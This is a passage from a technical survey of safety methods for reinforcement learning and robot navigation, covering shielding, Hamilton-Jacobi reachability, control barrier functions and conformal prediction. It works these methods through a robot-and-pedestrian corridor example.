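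To test the value of unshielded exploration, the researchers restricted the random steps to actions the shield allowed. The agent then stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough and the reward hardly changed, but in the antlion and gravity environments the agent missed more promising routes. It could get some of the information it needed only by taking actions that the shield would have blocked.

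The aircraft environment also needed the most data. In the other four, the shield could usually find actions below the 5% limit after one or two updates, but here it mostly had to choose the least risky ones. The researchers attribute this to the other plane's random movement. When an obstacle is static, an agent that repeats a route passes through the same few states, so the counts there grow quickly. When another plane changes altitude, the same route leads through different states in each episode, so each state gets less data. This plane was still an easy opponent because it moved with fixed probabilities, as the method assumes.

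### Checking that the fallback still works

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and analysing every combination in advance quickly becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions grows. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the decision the robot is about to make. Model predictive shielding requires a fallback policy and a set of resting states where the robot can safely remain, such as a car at a standstill or a hovering quadcopter. For each action that the task policy proposes, the shield does the following:

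1. It simulates the action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a resting state without a failure, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

A robot drives towards a wall at 4 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and decides every 0.5 seconds. It needs $4^2/(2 \times 4) = 2$ metres to stop, and at its current speed it travels another 2 metres between decisions. When the wall is 5 metres away, the robot may keep its speed, because it will have 3 metres left at the next decision and can still stop. At 3.5 metres it has to start braking at once, because waiting would leave it only 1.5 metres. It need not stop completely, because the task policy regains control as soon as its proposals pass the check again.

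The safety proof works step by step. The robot starts at rest. Every action the shield allows leads to a state from which the fallback can bring the robot to rest, and every fallback step continues a recovery the shield has already checked. The task policy can therefore be any neural network, trained or untrained. The designer can also train the part of the fallback that brings the robot to rest. If that part works badly, the shield interrupts the task policy more often, but the guarantee still holds. The computation for each decision grows only linearly with $N$.

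In return, Bastani assumes that the designer knows the robot's dynamics exactly, that these dynamics are deterministic, and that the robot perceives obstacles correctly. If these assumptions hold, no unsafe action occurs, even early on. The method also assumes that standing still is safe, which is true in front of a wall but not necessarily in front of a car driving towards the robot.

Bastani and colleagues later allowed for randomness. They model the robot as known dynamics plus a random disturbance, such as wind, whose distribution the designer also knows. An earlier version, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), had tried this too, but they report that it relied on shortcuts that invalidated its guarantee. Their own shield repeats the simulation $K$ times with different random disturbances and allows the action only if every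 run recovers. If the true chance of failure exceeded $\varepsilon$, then $K$ successes in a row would have a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. To keep the chance of such a mistake at or below $\delta$, the shield needs

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-\varepsilon))}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, each decision takes 459 simulations, and with $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and the same $\delta$, it takes about 460,000. Bastani and colleagues can guarantee safety over an unlimited time by making $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ smaller at every step. However, they expect practical systems to keep both constant, which limits only the risk per step.

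### Learning the dynamics with a Gaussian process

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the known dynamics with a model that the agent learns from its own experience. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is larger where the agent has little data. From the present state, the shield calculates how this uncertainty spreads while the fallback policy runs. This gives one ellipsoid per step, each meant to contain the robot's state with a chosen probability. The shield allows the task policy's action only if every ellipsoid avoids the failure set and the last one lies entirely within a region where the fallback can hold the robot indefinitely. This takes a single calculation instead of hundreds of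 thousands of simulations.

The designer must supply the fallback policy and that region before learning starts. This resolves the circularity because the agent can start somewhere safe and gather data outward from there. However, someone must already know enough about the dynamics near the resting position to show that the fallback works there. The guarantee also requires smooth dynamics, disturbances within known bounds, correct estimates of the model's uncertainty, and nearly Gaussian predictions. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption and found that it broadly held, but most of the later prediction steps in the obstacle-avoidance tasks failed their skewness test.

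In the experiments, the agent violated safety constraints at the beginning of training, when the model's uncertainty estimates were still inaccurate. By the end, its measured safety probability was 1 in all ten tasks, but this safety sometimes greatly reduced its reward. In a task that involved moving a cart while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned about 31 points. An agent trained with constrained policy optimization, a method that limits expected safety violations, earned 152 points and had a safety probability of 0.98.

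The largest task was a simulated one-legged hopping robot with an 11-dimensional state. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright for the whole episode but never used its task policy. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends on how large a region the fallback can control, and finding large regions for complex robots remains an open problem. The shield can handle moving obstacles if the designer knows how they move, but learning how they move is also an open problem.

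### Physical parameters that change between episodes

All of these methods learn one fixed environment. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider a robot whose mass, friction or other physical parameters can differ in every episode without the robot being able to observe them. Before training, they fit a set of neural networks $g_1, \dots, g_k$ to data from many versions of the environment. They then predict the next state as a weighted sum,

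$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The networks stay fixed, and only the weights $b_i$ depend on the hidden parameters. The robot can work out the weights from its recent movements by least squares, which is fast enough to repeat while it drives. The task policy also takes the weights as input, so both the policy and the shield adapt without retraining.

When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the task policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts an allowance for error from each predicted safety margin, and sets that allowance by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the size of past errors. It then picks at random among the actions with the largest remaining margins. If none of the remaining margins is positive, it takes the action whose margin is closest to positive.

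The resulting guarantee limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to $\delta + \bar\varepsilon(1-\delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed the allowance, and $\bar\varepsilon$ accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2%, which permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 even if the shield always finds a safe action. The bound also depends on the error allowance remaining accurate as conditions change.

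They tested the method in simulation with two kinds of robot and four tasks. During training, they drew each parameter from the range 0.3 to 1.7. For the tests, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Combined with a training objective that discourages unsafe actions, the shield gave a better balance of reward and safety than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The shield made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run.

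The method lowers the rate of unsafe actions but does not rule them out at any stage. It also needs a large dataset before learning starts. In this case, a policy trained by a standard algorithm collected 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Kwon and colleagues warn that the shield may fail if the dataset doesn't cover extreme conditions well. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulate over longer horizons. Unlike model predictive shielding, it doesn't check whether the robot could still stop afterwards, so it can let a heavy robot on a slippery floor go too fast for braking to help.

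## How does reachability analysis guard against every move another agent could make?

The designer specifies limits on what each agent can do, such as a top speed, and reachability analysis computes every state that could follow. A shield built on this analysis covers any behaviour within those limits, including behaviour nobody has seen before, so there is no need to learn how other agents are likely to move.

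### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state a system could be in after a given time. Someone who walks at up to 2 m/s in a corridor could be anywhere within 1 metre of their current position after half a second, so their forward reachable set is a 2-metre stretch of corridor.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which one player tries to steer the system into a target and the other tries to steer it away. The backward reachable set, computed from the end of the period to its beginning, contains the states from which the first player can succeed whatever the other does. In the paper's example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. The target is the failure set, all the states in which they are closer than that. The backward reachable set contains the states from which one aircraft could force such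 an approach despite the other's best manoeuvre.

Strictly, this set covers only failures at the final instant. A set computed for 60 seconds could miss a collision between two aircraft after 30 seconds if their courses would put them miles apart by the end. Safety analysis therefore normally uses a backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure could occur at any time during the period.

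### A robot and a person in a corridor

Suppose the robot that was driving towards a wall now drives along a corridor towards a person. It still travels at 4 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.5 seconds. The person can approach at up to 2 m/s. If we ignore the size of their bodies, they collide when the gap between them reaches zero.

If the robot brakes at once, it stops after 1 second and 2 metres. The person can walk 2 metres in that second, so the robot needs a gap of 4 metres. If the robot holds its speed until the next decision and then brakes, it stops after 1.5 seconds and 4 metres. The person can walk 3 metres in that time, so the robot needs a gap of 7 metres. Gaps of 2 and 4 metres were enough in front of the wall because the wall doesn't move.

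Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give the general condition. For a robot with speed $v$, braking power $b$ and decision interval $\varepsilon$, and an obstacle with top speed $V_{\max}$, holding speed is safe if

$$\text{gap} > \frac{v^2}{2b} + V_{\max}\frac{v}{b} + \varepsilon\,(v + V_{\max}).$$

The first two terms are the distances that the robot and the obstacle cover while the robot brakes. The third is the combined distance they cover before braking starts. If the robot could also accelerate at 2 m/s² during that half-second, it would need almost 9 metres. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to check their result for all values of these parameters. The result also covers robots that drive in curves and obstacles that change direction at will.

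The proof counts a collision only if the robot is moving when it happens, a criterion known as passive safety. Without this rule, no gap in the corridor would be large enough to guarantee safety, because the person can always walk up to the stopped robot and touch it. Every state would then lie in the backward reachable tube, and the safe set would be empty.

Mitsch and colleagues also point out that a passively safe robot may stop where others can no longer avoid hitting it, for example right in front of a cyclist. They therefore prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave the other agent enough room to react and stop. If the person in the corridor needs 0.5 seconds to react and then slows down at 2 m/s², this adds 2 metres to each gap. But the designer then has to know how people react as well as how fast they walk.

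### The safety value function

The corridor is easy to solve by hand because the robot's best action and the person's most dangerous move are obvious. In general, the analysis has to find both. It uses a margin function $g(x)$, which is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. In the corridor, the margin is the gap. The safety value function $V(x)$ is the largest margin that the agent can guarantee to maintain from state $x$ onwards.

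That smallest margin occurs either now or later, so $V(x)$ is the lesser of the present margin and the smallest future one. The next state $f(x,u,d)$ depends on the agent's action $u$ and on the disturbance $d$, which is the input the agent does not control. Here, $d$ is the person's motion. This gives the Isaacs equation, which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write as

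$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u}\, \min_{d}\, V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The innermost term, $V(f(x,u,d))$, is the margin the agent can guarantee from the next state. The minimum over $d$ selects the most harmful move within the limits, and the maximum over $u$ selects the action that does best against it. The outer minimum includes the present margin, so a large future margin cannot offset a collision now.

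The order of the maximum and the minimum gives the disturbance an advantage, because $d$ may depend on the action the agent has just chosen. Bansal and colleagues explain that this makes sense even for wind, which doesn't react to the agent, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for the chosen action.

The safe set contains the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. To compute $V$, a program starts with $V = g$ and applies the equation until the values stop changing. This is the same safety game as on the drone's grid, except that each state gets a margin instead of a yes-or-no answer.

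In the corridor example, the value stops changing after two rounds. Contact after the robot has stopped does not count, so the calculation can treat the gap as fixed from then on. Suppose the robot starts at 4 m/s with a gap of $D$ metres. In the first half-second of braking, the robot slows to 2 m/s and the gap shrinks by up to 2.5 metres. In the next half-second, the robot stops and the gap shrinks by up to another 1.5 metres. The value is $D - 2.5$ after the first round and $D - 4$ after the second. At 4 m/s, the safe set therefore begins at a gap of 4 metres, which matches the calculation by hand.

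In continuous time, the equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs partial differential equation, which gives Hamilton–Jacobi reachability its name. The equation's central term is $\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$, the rate at which the value changes when both sides play their best moves.

### From the value function to a safety filter

The filter that Oh and colleagues describe needs only one check. If the task policy's action leads to a non-negative value for every permitted disturbance, the filter lets it pass. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over and applies the action that achieves the maximum in the Isaacs equation. For the robot at 4 m/s, the decisions are as follows.

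| Gap now | Value now | Lowest value after holding speed for one step | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4 | 1 | allow |
| 7 m | 3 | 0 | allow |
| 6 m | 2 | −1 | brake |
| 4 m | 0 | −3 | brake |
| 3.5 m | −0.5 | −3.5 | brake, without a guarantee |

No filter can allow more than this one and still give the same guarantee, because any set of states within which a controller can keep the system safe forever is contained in the set where $V$ is non-negative (*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, 2026). At 6 metres, for instance, holding speed is unsafe because the person could walk in a permitted way that makes a collision unavoidable.

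### Control barrier functions

The filter in the table lets the robot drive at full speed until the last safe moment, then makes it brake as hard as it can. If the task policy keeps commanding high speed, the robot switches back and forth between driving and braking, a problem that Oh and colleagues describe as widely reported.

A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how quickly the margin may shrink. It is a function $h$ that is negative throughout the failure set. Wherever $h(x) \ge 0$, the agent must have an action that satisfies, for every permitted disturbance,

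$$h\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $h$ is non-negative now, it is also non-negative at the next step, and so on forever. The filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that meets the condition. In continuous time, the condition becomes $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ for some positive $\gamma$, so the margin can shrink no faster than exponentially.

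We can use $V$ as the barrier function in the corridor and set $\kappa = 0.5$, so that $V$ can fall by at most half at each decision. At 8 metres $V$ is 4, so it must be at least 2 after the next step. Holding speed could reduce it to 1, but braking at about 1.2 m/s² is enough to keep it at 2 or above. The switching filter would not brake at all at this distance. With the barrier condition, the robot starts braking at gaps below 10 metres instead of 7, so the trip takes somewhat longer but is smoother.

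Finding a barrier function is usually the hard part. An engineer can propose a formula and prove that it meets the condition, but it often protects only part of the safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that the safety value function is always a valid barrier function and protects the whole safe set. The main step in the proof is that, from any safe state, the fallback action keeps $V$ from falling, so at least one action always meets the condition. They also derived a barrier function by hand for a pendulum that has to stay within 60 degrees of upright despite pushes of limited force. This function protected a substantially smaller set than the true safe set, which they computed on a grid.

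### Predicting every position at once

The value function is computed in advance for every state. Set-based methods instead compute forward reachable sets during operation, starting from the present state. They compare the region the robot could occupy under its plan with the region another agent could occupy at the same time. If the two overlap, the plan is not safe.

To do this quickly, a program needs shapes that are easy to calculate with. A popular choice is the zonotope, which consists of a centre $c$ and vectors $g_1,\dots,g_k$ that stretch it in different directions:

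$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \Big\}.$$

A zonotope with one vector is a line segment, and one with two vectors that point in different directions is a parallelogram. If the dynamics are linear, a program moves a zonotope forward in time by transforming its centre and vectors, and accounts for an uncertain input by adding vectors. The computation required grows far more slowly with the number of dimensions than it does on a grid. When the exact region has another shape, the program encloses it in a larger zonotope, so the method may reject a safe plan but does not accept a dangerous one.

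Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues built a shield from polynomial zonotopes in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022). These shapes can have curved edges, so they can follow nonlinear motion more closely. The formula for the robot's reachable set contains the action as a variable, so an optimiser can search the actions whose reachable sets avoid all obstacles for the one closest to the agent's proposal. The safety guarantee allows for process noise, measurement errors and moving obstacles.

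The same kind of projection would let the robot in the corridor brake less abruptly. At a gap of 5 metres, holding speed is unsafe, so the switching filter brakes at 4 m/s². The nearest safe action is to brake at about 2.5 m/s² for half a second, but the robot must then brake fully at the next decision if the person keeps coming.

Forward sets can be more conservative than the value function because they do not account for the robot's ability to react to the other agent. If a person reaches a fork and could take either branch, their forward set soon covers both, so no fixed plan to enter either branch counts as safe. The value function accounts for the robot's option to wait, see which way the person goes and take the other branch. A robot that replans at every step regains some of this ability to react.

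### Physical limits and traffic rules

On a road, forward sets based on physical limits alone grow quickly. A car that drives at 25 m/s and can speed up or slow down at 8 m/s² could be anywhere along a 72-metre stretch after three seconds, in any lane it has time to reach. An automated car that had to avoid all of that space would often have no path to take.

Traffic rules make the reachable sets smaller. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which computes all the space that another car could occupy and then removes whatever breaks a rule. On a road with a no-passing sign, removing only the forbidden areas still leaves more space than the other car could legally use. The paper's method finds a smaller region that still contains every legal behaviour, which makes it easier for the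 automated car to find a safe path.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies such predictions to driving decisions made by a large language model. Its guarantee covers every behaviour of other road users that fits the assumed traffic rules and motion models. The system also predicts the most likely path of the car ahead to enforce the rule about following distance, but the collision guarantee comes from the full sets.

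The guarantee does not cover a driver who passes despite the sign. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) discusses a version of this idea called legal safety, in which the designer checks the automated car only against drivers who obey the rules. The argument is that the car is then not liable for any collision. This may settle who pays for the damage, but it does not protect the passengers when another driver breaks a rule.

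### When an assumption is wrong

The guarantee requires a correct model of the dynamics, correct limits on every agent and accurate knowledge of the current state. In the corridor example, we can calculate the effect of an error in each.

On a wet floor, the robot may brake at only 2 m/s². It then takes 2 seconds and 4 metres to stop, and the person walks another 4 metres in that time. Even if it brakes at once, it needs a gap of 8 metres instead of 4. If the floor is dry but the person runs at 5 m/s, a robot that held its speed at a gap of 7 metres and then braked would still be moving at about 2.8 m/s when they collide. If a sensor overstates the gap by half a metre, the robot may brake half a metre too late.

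A designer can easily allow for known errors by assuming the worst braking power that the floor might permit, or by adding the largest possible sensor error to the gap. Mitsch and colleagues proved that versions of their controller remain safe when position, speed and braking power are uncertain within fixed limits. The main danger is an error larger than the designer allowed for.

Conditions can also change after the designer has computed the safe set. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, call a safe set computed for outdated conditions "a stale safety guarantee". Their program runs on graphics processors and solves small problems fast enough to repeat the analysis while the robot moves. Repeating the analysis helps if the robot detects the change, such as a wet floor or a shift in the wind, and estimates the new conditions correctly.

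### Noise without a limit

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as safe only if every possible next state is in the safe set. But many statistical models set no limit on the disturbance. A Gaussian distribution, for example, gives some probability to every speed, however high. If the person's speed were Gaussian, they could close any gap and no action of the moving robot would count as safe, so the designer has to cut the distribution off somewhere.

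Suppose the person's approach speed is drawn independently at each half-second step, with a mean of 1 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.32 m/s. It then stays below 2 m/s with a probability of about 0.999 per step. Over 1,000 steps, which take a little over eight minutes, the speed stays below that limit throughout with a probability of only $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the worst-case proof covers the entire run only with that probability. The chance of a collision is lower than the remaining 63%, because a fast step is dangerous only when the gap is close to the minimum.

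In theory, the designer can fix this by raising the limit to about 2.4 m/s, so that it holds for all 1,000 steps with a probability of 0.99. The gap needed to hold speed then grows only from 7 metres to about 7.5. However, this calculation assumes that the Gaussian describes very rare speeds correctly, and data about people walking are little help in estimating how often someone starts to run.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

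The standard criticism of this kind of analysis is that it makes robots too cautious. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that planning for the worst disturbance can lead to excessively conservative solutions, and they consider random disturbances a more reasonable model. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, similarly objects that safety filters which assume the other agent could take any possible action at any time can make the robot too defensive to do its job efficiently.

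The corridor example supports the complaint. Very few people walk straight at an approaching robot without slowing down, yet the filter brakes at 6 metres for everyone. If it also had to guard against a sprinter at 12 m/s, the robot would need a gap of 22 metres to hold its speed.

Defenders can reply that covering every permitted behaviour requires this caution. For given limits, a filter based on the value function already allows as much as any safe filter can. Letting the robot hold its speed at 6 metres would mean ruling out some of the person's permitted movements. The disagreement is therefore about which movements to allow for, which can't be settled mathematically. How much the caution restricts the robot also depends on its speed. At 1 m/s, it needs just over 2 metres to continue for another step, so in a busy corridor it can slow down and keep going.

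The gap the robot needs to brake safely depends on what it assumes the person will do. If the person stands still, 2 metres is enough, and if they cooperate by backing away at 2 m/s, half a metre is enough. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) compute both cooperative and worst-case value functions for pairs of aircraft. The cooperative function takes the maximum over both agents' actions, while the worst-case function takes the minimum over the other agent's actions.

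They use the cooperative function for air taxis that all run the same filter. Each aircraft solves the same optimisation problem for the pair and carries out its half of the solution. In a simulation, two air taxis that started near the edge of the cooperative safe set both reached their destinations safely. This works only if the other agent does its half, which is a fair assumption within one company's fleet but not for a pedestrian. The method also applies to pairs, and the two halves can conflict with what a third aircraft needs.

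### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

To solve the Isaacs equation, a program usually stores $V$ at the points of a grid that covers all states. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives an example with 101 points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion. With six variables, storing even one number at each point takes several terabytes of memory.

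Bui, Giovanis and colleagues describe a program in *OptimizedDP* (2022) that handles up to six variables, which they consider the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. With six variables, that memory holds a grid of about 40 points per variable, or one every half metre along a 20-metre corridor. With seven, it holds only 23 points per variable, almost a metre apart, which is too coarse when a gap of 3.5 metres is dangerous and one of 4 is safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise puts the usual limit at five or six variables.

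Faster hardware changes this only slightly. The program by Weekly and Bayen solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable it took 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that makes 30 decisions a second. They acknowledge that the exponential growth remains.

Each additional agent adds several dimensions to the state, and a grid can handle only a limited number. An air taxi in the model by Choi and colleagues has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Two air taxis have eight variables, or five if the program tracks only where one aircraft is relative to the other. Computing the value function for such a pair took up to an hour on a graphics processor. A third aircraft raises the count to nine, which is too many for a grid. Neural networks can approximate the value function in far higher dimensions, but their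 errors can make a dangerous state look safe.

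## How is a learned forecast of other agents turned into a safety constraint?

To turn a forecast into a safety constraint, the designer draws a region around another agent's predicted position and requires the robot to stay outside it. Conformal prediction sets the size of this region from the predictor's past errors. The region is usually much smaller than the set of all positions the agent could physically reach, so the robot can drive less cautiously, but the designer accepts a small probability that the agent leaves the region. This probability is accurate only if other agents keep behaving as they did when the designer collected the data.

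### From past positions to future ones

A trajectory predictor estimates an agent's position at each of the next few time steps from its recent positions. Many predictors are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. To look further ahead, the network treats its first estimate as an observation and predicts the next position from it, so an early error carries over into all later positions. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that runs one LSTM per pedestrian and pools information between them, because people in a crowd steer around each other.

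A plain LSTM doesn't indicate how wrong its estimates may be. Some predictors also output a variance, which a planner can treat as the spread of a Gaussian distribution around the estimate. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, call such methods heuristic because they rest on assumptions about the predictor and the agents. The network learns the variance from its training data, and the variance isn't guaranteed to match the network's errors on new people. It can be small when the error is large, so the designer has to compare the forecasts with what people actually did.

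### Turning past errors into a region

Conformal prediction makes this comparison on calibration cases, which are recordings that the designer kept out of the predictor's training. Each case gets an error score, usually the distance between the predicted position $\hat Y_i$ and the true one $Y_i$:

$$R_i = \lVert Y_i - \hat Y_i \rVert.$$

The designer sorts the $K$ scores from smallest to largest and picks a failure probability $\varepsilon$. The radius of the region is the score in position

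$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $p$ is larger than $K$, the radius is infinite.

This rule works because, if the new case is just like the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places in the combined ranking. The new error exceeds the radius only if it lands above place $p$, and the formula sets $p$ so that this happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This reasoning doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor, although a bad predictor gets a large radius.

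A 95% region therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases. With 19, the new error is the largest of all 20 with probability 1/20, so the largest calibration error is a valid radius. With 18, that probability rises to 1/19, or about 5.3%, so even the largest calibration error is too small a radius to guarantee 95% coverage, and the formula gives an infinite radius.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. A designer who collects only 19 calibration cases may happen to get unusually predictable people, and one in ten designers with that many cases gets a radius that covers less than 89% of new cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, 99 designers in 100 get a radius that covers at least about 93%.

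### The corridor with a forecast

Suppose the robot in the corridor has a predictor that forecasts the person ahead will stay put, with a 95% error radius of 0.8 metres. If the robot holds its speed of 4 m/s until the next decision and then brakes, it covers 4 metres. Since the person could be 0.8 metres closer than forecast, the robot needs a gap of 4.8 metres to continue, compared with 7 metres under the worst-case filter.

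Suppose the gap is exactly 4.8 metres and the person starts walking towards the robot at 2 m/s. By the next decision, the robot has covered 2 metres and the person 1 metre, which leaves 1.8 metres. The robot brakes as hard as it can, but they collide about a third of a second later, with the robot still moving at about 2.6 m/s. The worst-case filter would have made the robot brake at 4.8 metres, and it would have stopped in time.

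This collision is consistent with the 95% guarantee, because the person is one of the 5% who leave the region. Many of that 5% do no harm, because they step aside or walk away, or the robot is still far off. A forecast can also require more distance than the worst case does. If the predictor expects the person to approach at 2 m/s with the same error radius, the robot needs 7.8 metres, compared with 7 metres in the worst case. The designer can then remove the parts of the region that the person cannot physically reach, which brings the distance back to 7 metres.

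### Covering a whole trajectory

The radius in the corridor must remain valid until the robot has stopped, which takes three half-second steps. If each step has its own 95% region, the probability that the person is outside the region in at least one step can be as high as 15%.

Lindemann and colleagues make the regions hold at all steps together by dividing the allowed failure probability among the steps. For a 95% guarantee over three steps, each region may fail with probability 1/60, which requires at least 59 calibration cases. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps requires at least 399. The method is valid however the errors at different steps are related, but it makes the regions larger than necessary because a forecast that is wrong at one step tends to be wrong at the next. In one of their simulations, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside the 95% regions for all 20 steps, when 475 would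 have been enough for 95% coverage.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each recorded trajectory a single score, its largest error at any step. With this score, 19 trajectories are again enough for 95% coverage. But every step gets the same radius, so the robot keeps as far from a position predicted half a second ahead as from one predicted ten seconds ahead, where the forecast is much less accurate. The 0.8-metre radius in the corridor is of this type.

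### Coverage on average and in each situation

Suppose that of every 100 people the predictor expects to stay put, 96 stay within 0.8 metres and four walk straight towards the robot. The region covers 96% of people on average, so the guarantee holds. But it covers none of the people who walk, and the robot needs protection only when someone walks towards it.

In *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, Jiashen Hu (2026) tested a safety filter on a simulated drone in a crowd of moving obstacles. The filter assumes a limit on how quickly obstacles can change their velocity and adjusts that limit from the errors it observes. When all obstacles shared one limit, the many fast obstacles lowered the limit because they mostly kept a steady course. Slow obstacles can set off abruptly, and the shared limit was too low in 59% of those cases. With separate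 limits for slow and fast obstacles, the miss rate stayed below 1% in the crowd and in the other scenes where obstacles gave way to a stopped drone. The drone had no collisions with either version, partly because it replanned so often.

Splitting the data helps only with groups that the designer has thought of, and each group needs enough calibration cases. People who suddenly run at a robot, for example, are rare in any dataset. Hu's filter handles rare groups sensibly by keeping the worst-case limit until it has data on them.

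### A guarantee for a whole trip

Lindemann and colleagues put these regions into a planner that uses model predictive control. The robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. To keep a distance of at least $d$ from a person, every plan made at time $t$ must satisfy

$$\lVert x_\tau - \hat Y_{\tau|t} \rVert \ge d + C_{\tau|t}$$

for each future step $\tau$ within the planning horizon. Here $x_\tau$ is the robot's planned position, $\hat Y_{\tau|t}$ is the forecast and $C_{\tau|t}$ is the radius. As long as the forecast error stays below the radius, the true distance is at least $d$. Lindemann and colleagues prove that the robot keeps this distance for a whole trip with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability they divide among the steps.

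The theorem has four premises. The robot must move according to a known, deterministic model and observe everyone's current position. The designer needs recordings drawn independently from the same distribution as the movements of the people the robot will meet. The robot's actions must not change how those people move. The planner must find a plan that satisfies the constraint at every step.

The last premise, that some plan always satisfies the constraint, assumes away much of the difficulty. Because the robot carries out only the first step of each plan, the proof uses only the regions for one step ahead and does not show that the robot can stop. A robot at 4 m/s could respect the half-second region at every decision and still end up too close to a person to brake in time. No plan would then satisfy the constraint, and the theorem would not apply. A longer planning horizon makes this less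 likely. Model predictive shielding instead checks before each action that a fallback policy can still bring the robot to rest.

In the second of their two simulations, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. It broke the distance constraint in 1 of 100 runs, while the theorem allowed 5. However, to make the method workable, the researchers had relaxed it by letting the planner violate the constraint, with a penalty, when it had no other option, and by using the smallest radius found at any time for each look-ahead. The theorem does not strictly cover this version. The pedestrians also followed recorded trajectories, so they could not react to the car.

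### Adjusting the region on the way

Dixit and colleagues drop the requirement that the robot meets people like those in the recordings. Their planner starts with no calibration set and learns from its errors as it goes. It uses a working failure probability $\delta_t$ in the quantile rule and updates it after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is a learning rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the agent left its region (a miss) and 0 if it stayed inside (a hit). A miss lowers $\delta_t$, which enlarges the next region, while a hit raises $\delta_t$ slightly. With a 5% target, 19 hits raise $\delta_t$ as much as one miss lowers it.

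This rule keeps the miss rate near the target in the long run even if the agents change their behaviour. If $\delta_t$ starts at 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees average coverage of at least 94.4% over 1,000 steps, but only 89% over 100. As before, the guarantee applies only to forecasts one step ahead, and the planner must find a plan at every step.

An average over time is also a poor guide to any particular moment. With these settings, an agent could leave its region six times in a row before $\delta_t$ fell below zero, at which point the rule makes the region infinite. In the corridor, six steps last 3 seconds, long enough for a collision. An infinite region would leave the robot nowhere to go, so Dixit and colleagues cap it at the largest error physically possible. The method therefore falls back on the worst-case limits from reachability analysis when the forecasts fail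 badly enough.

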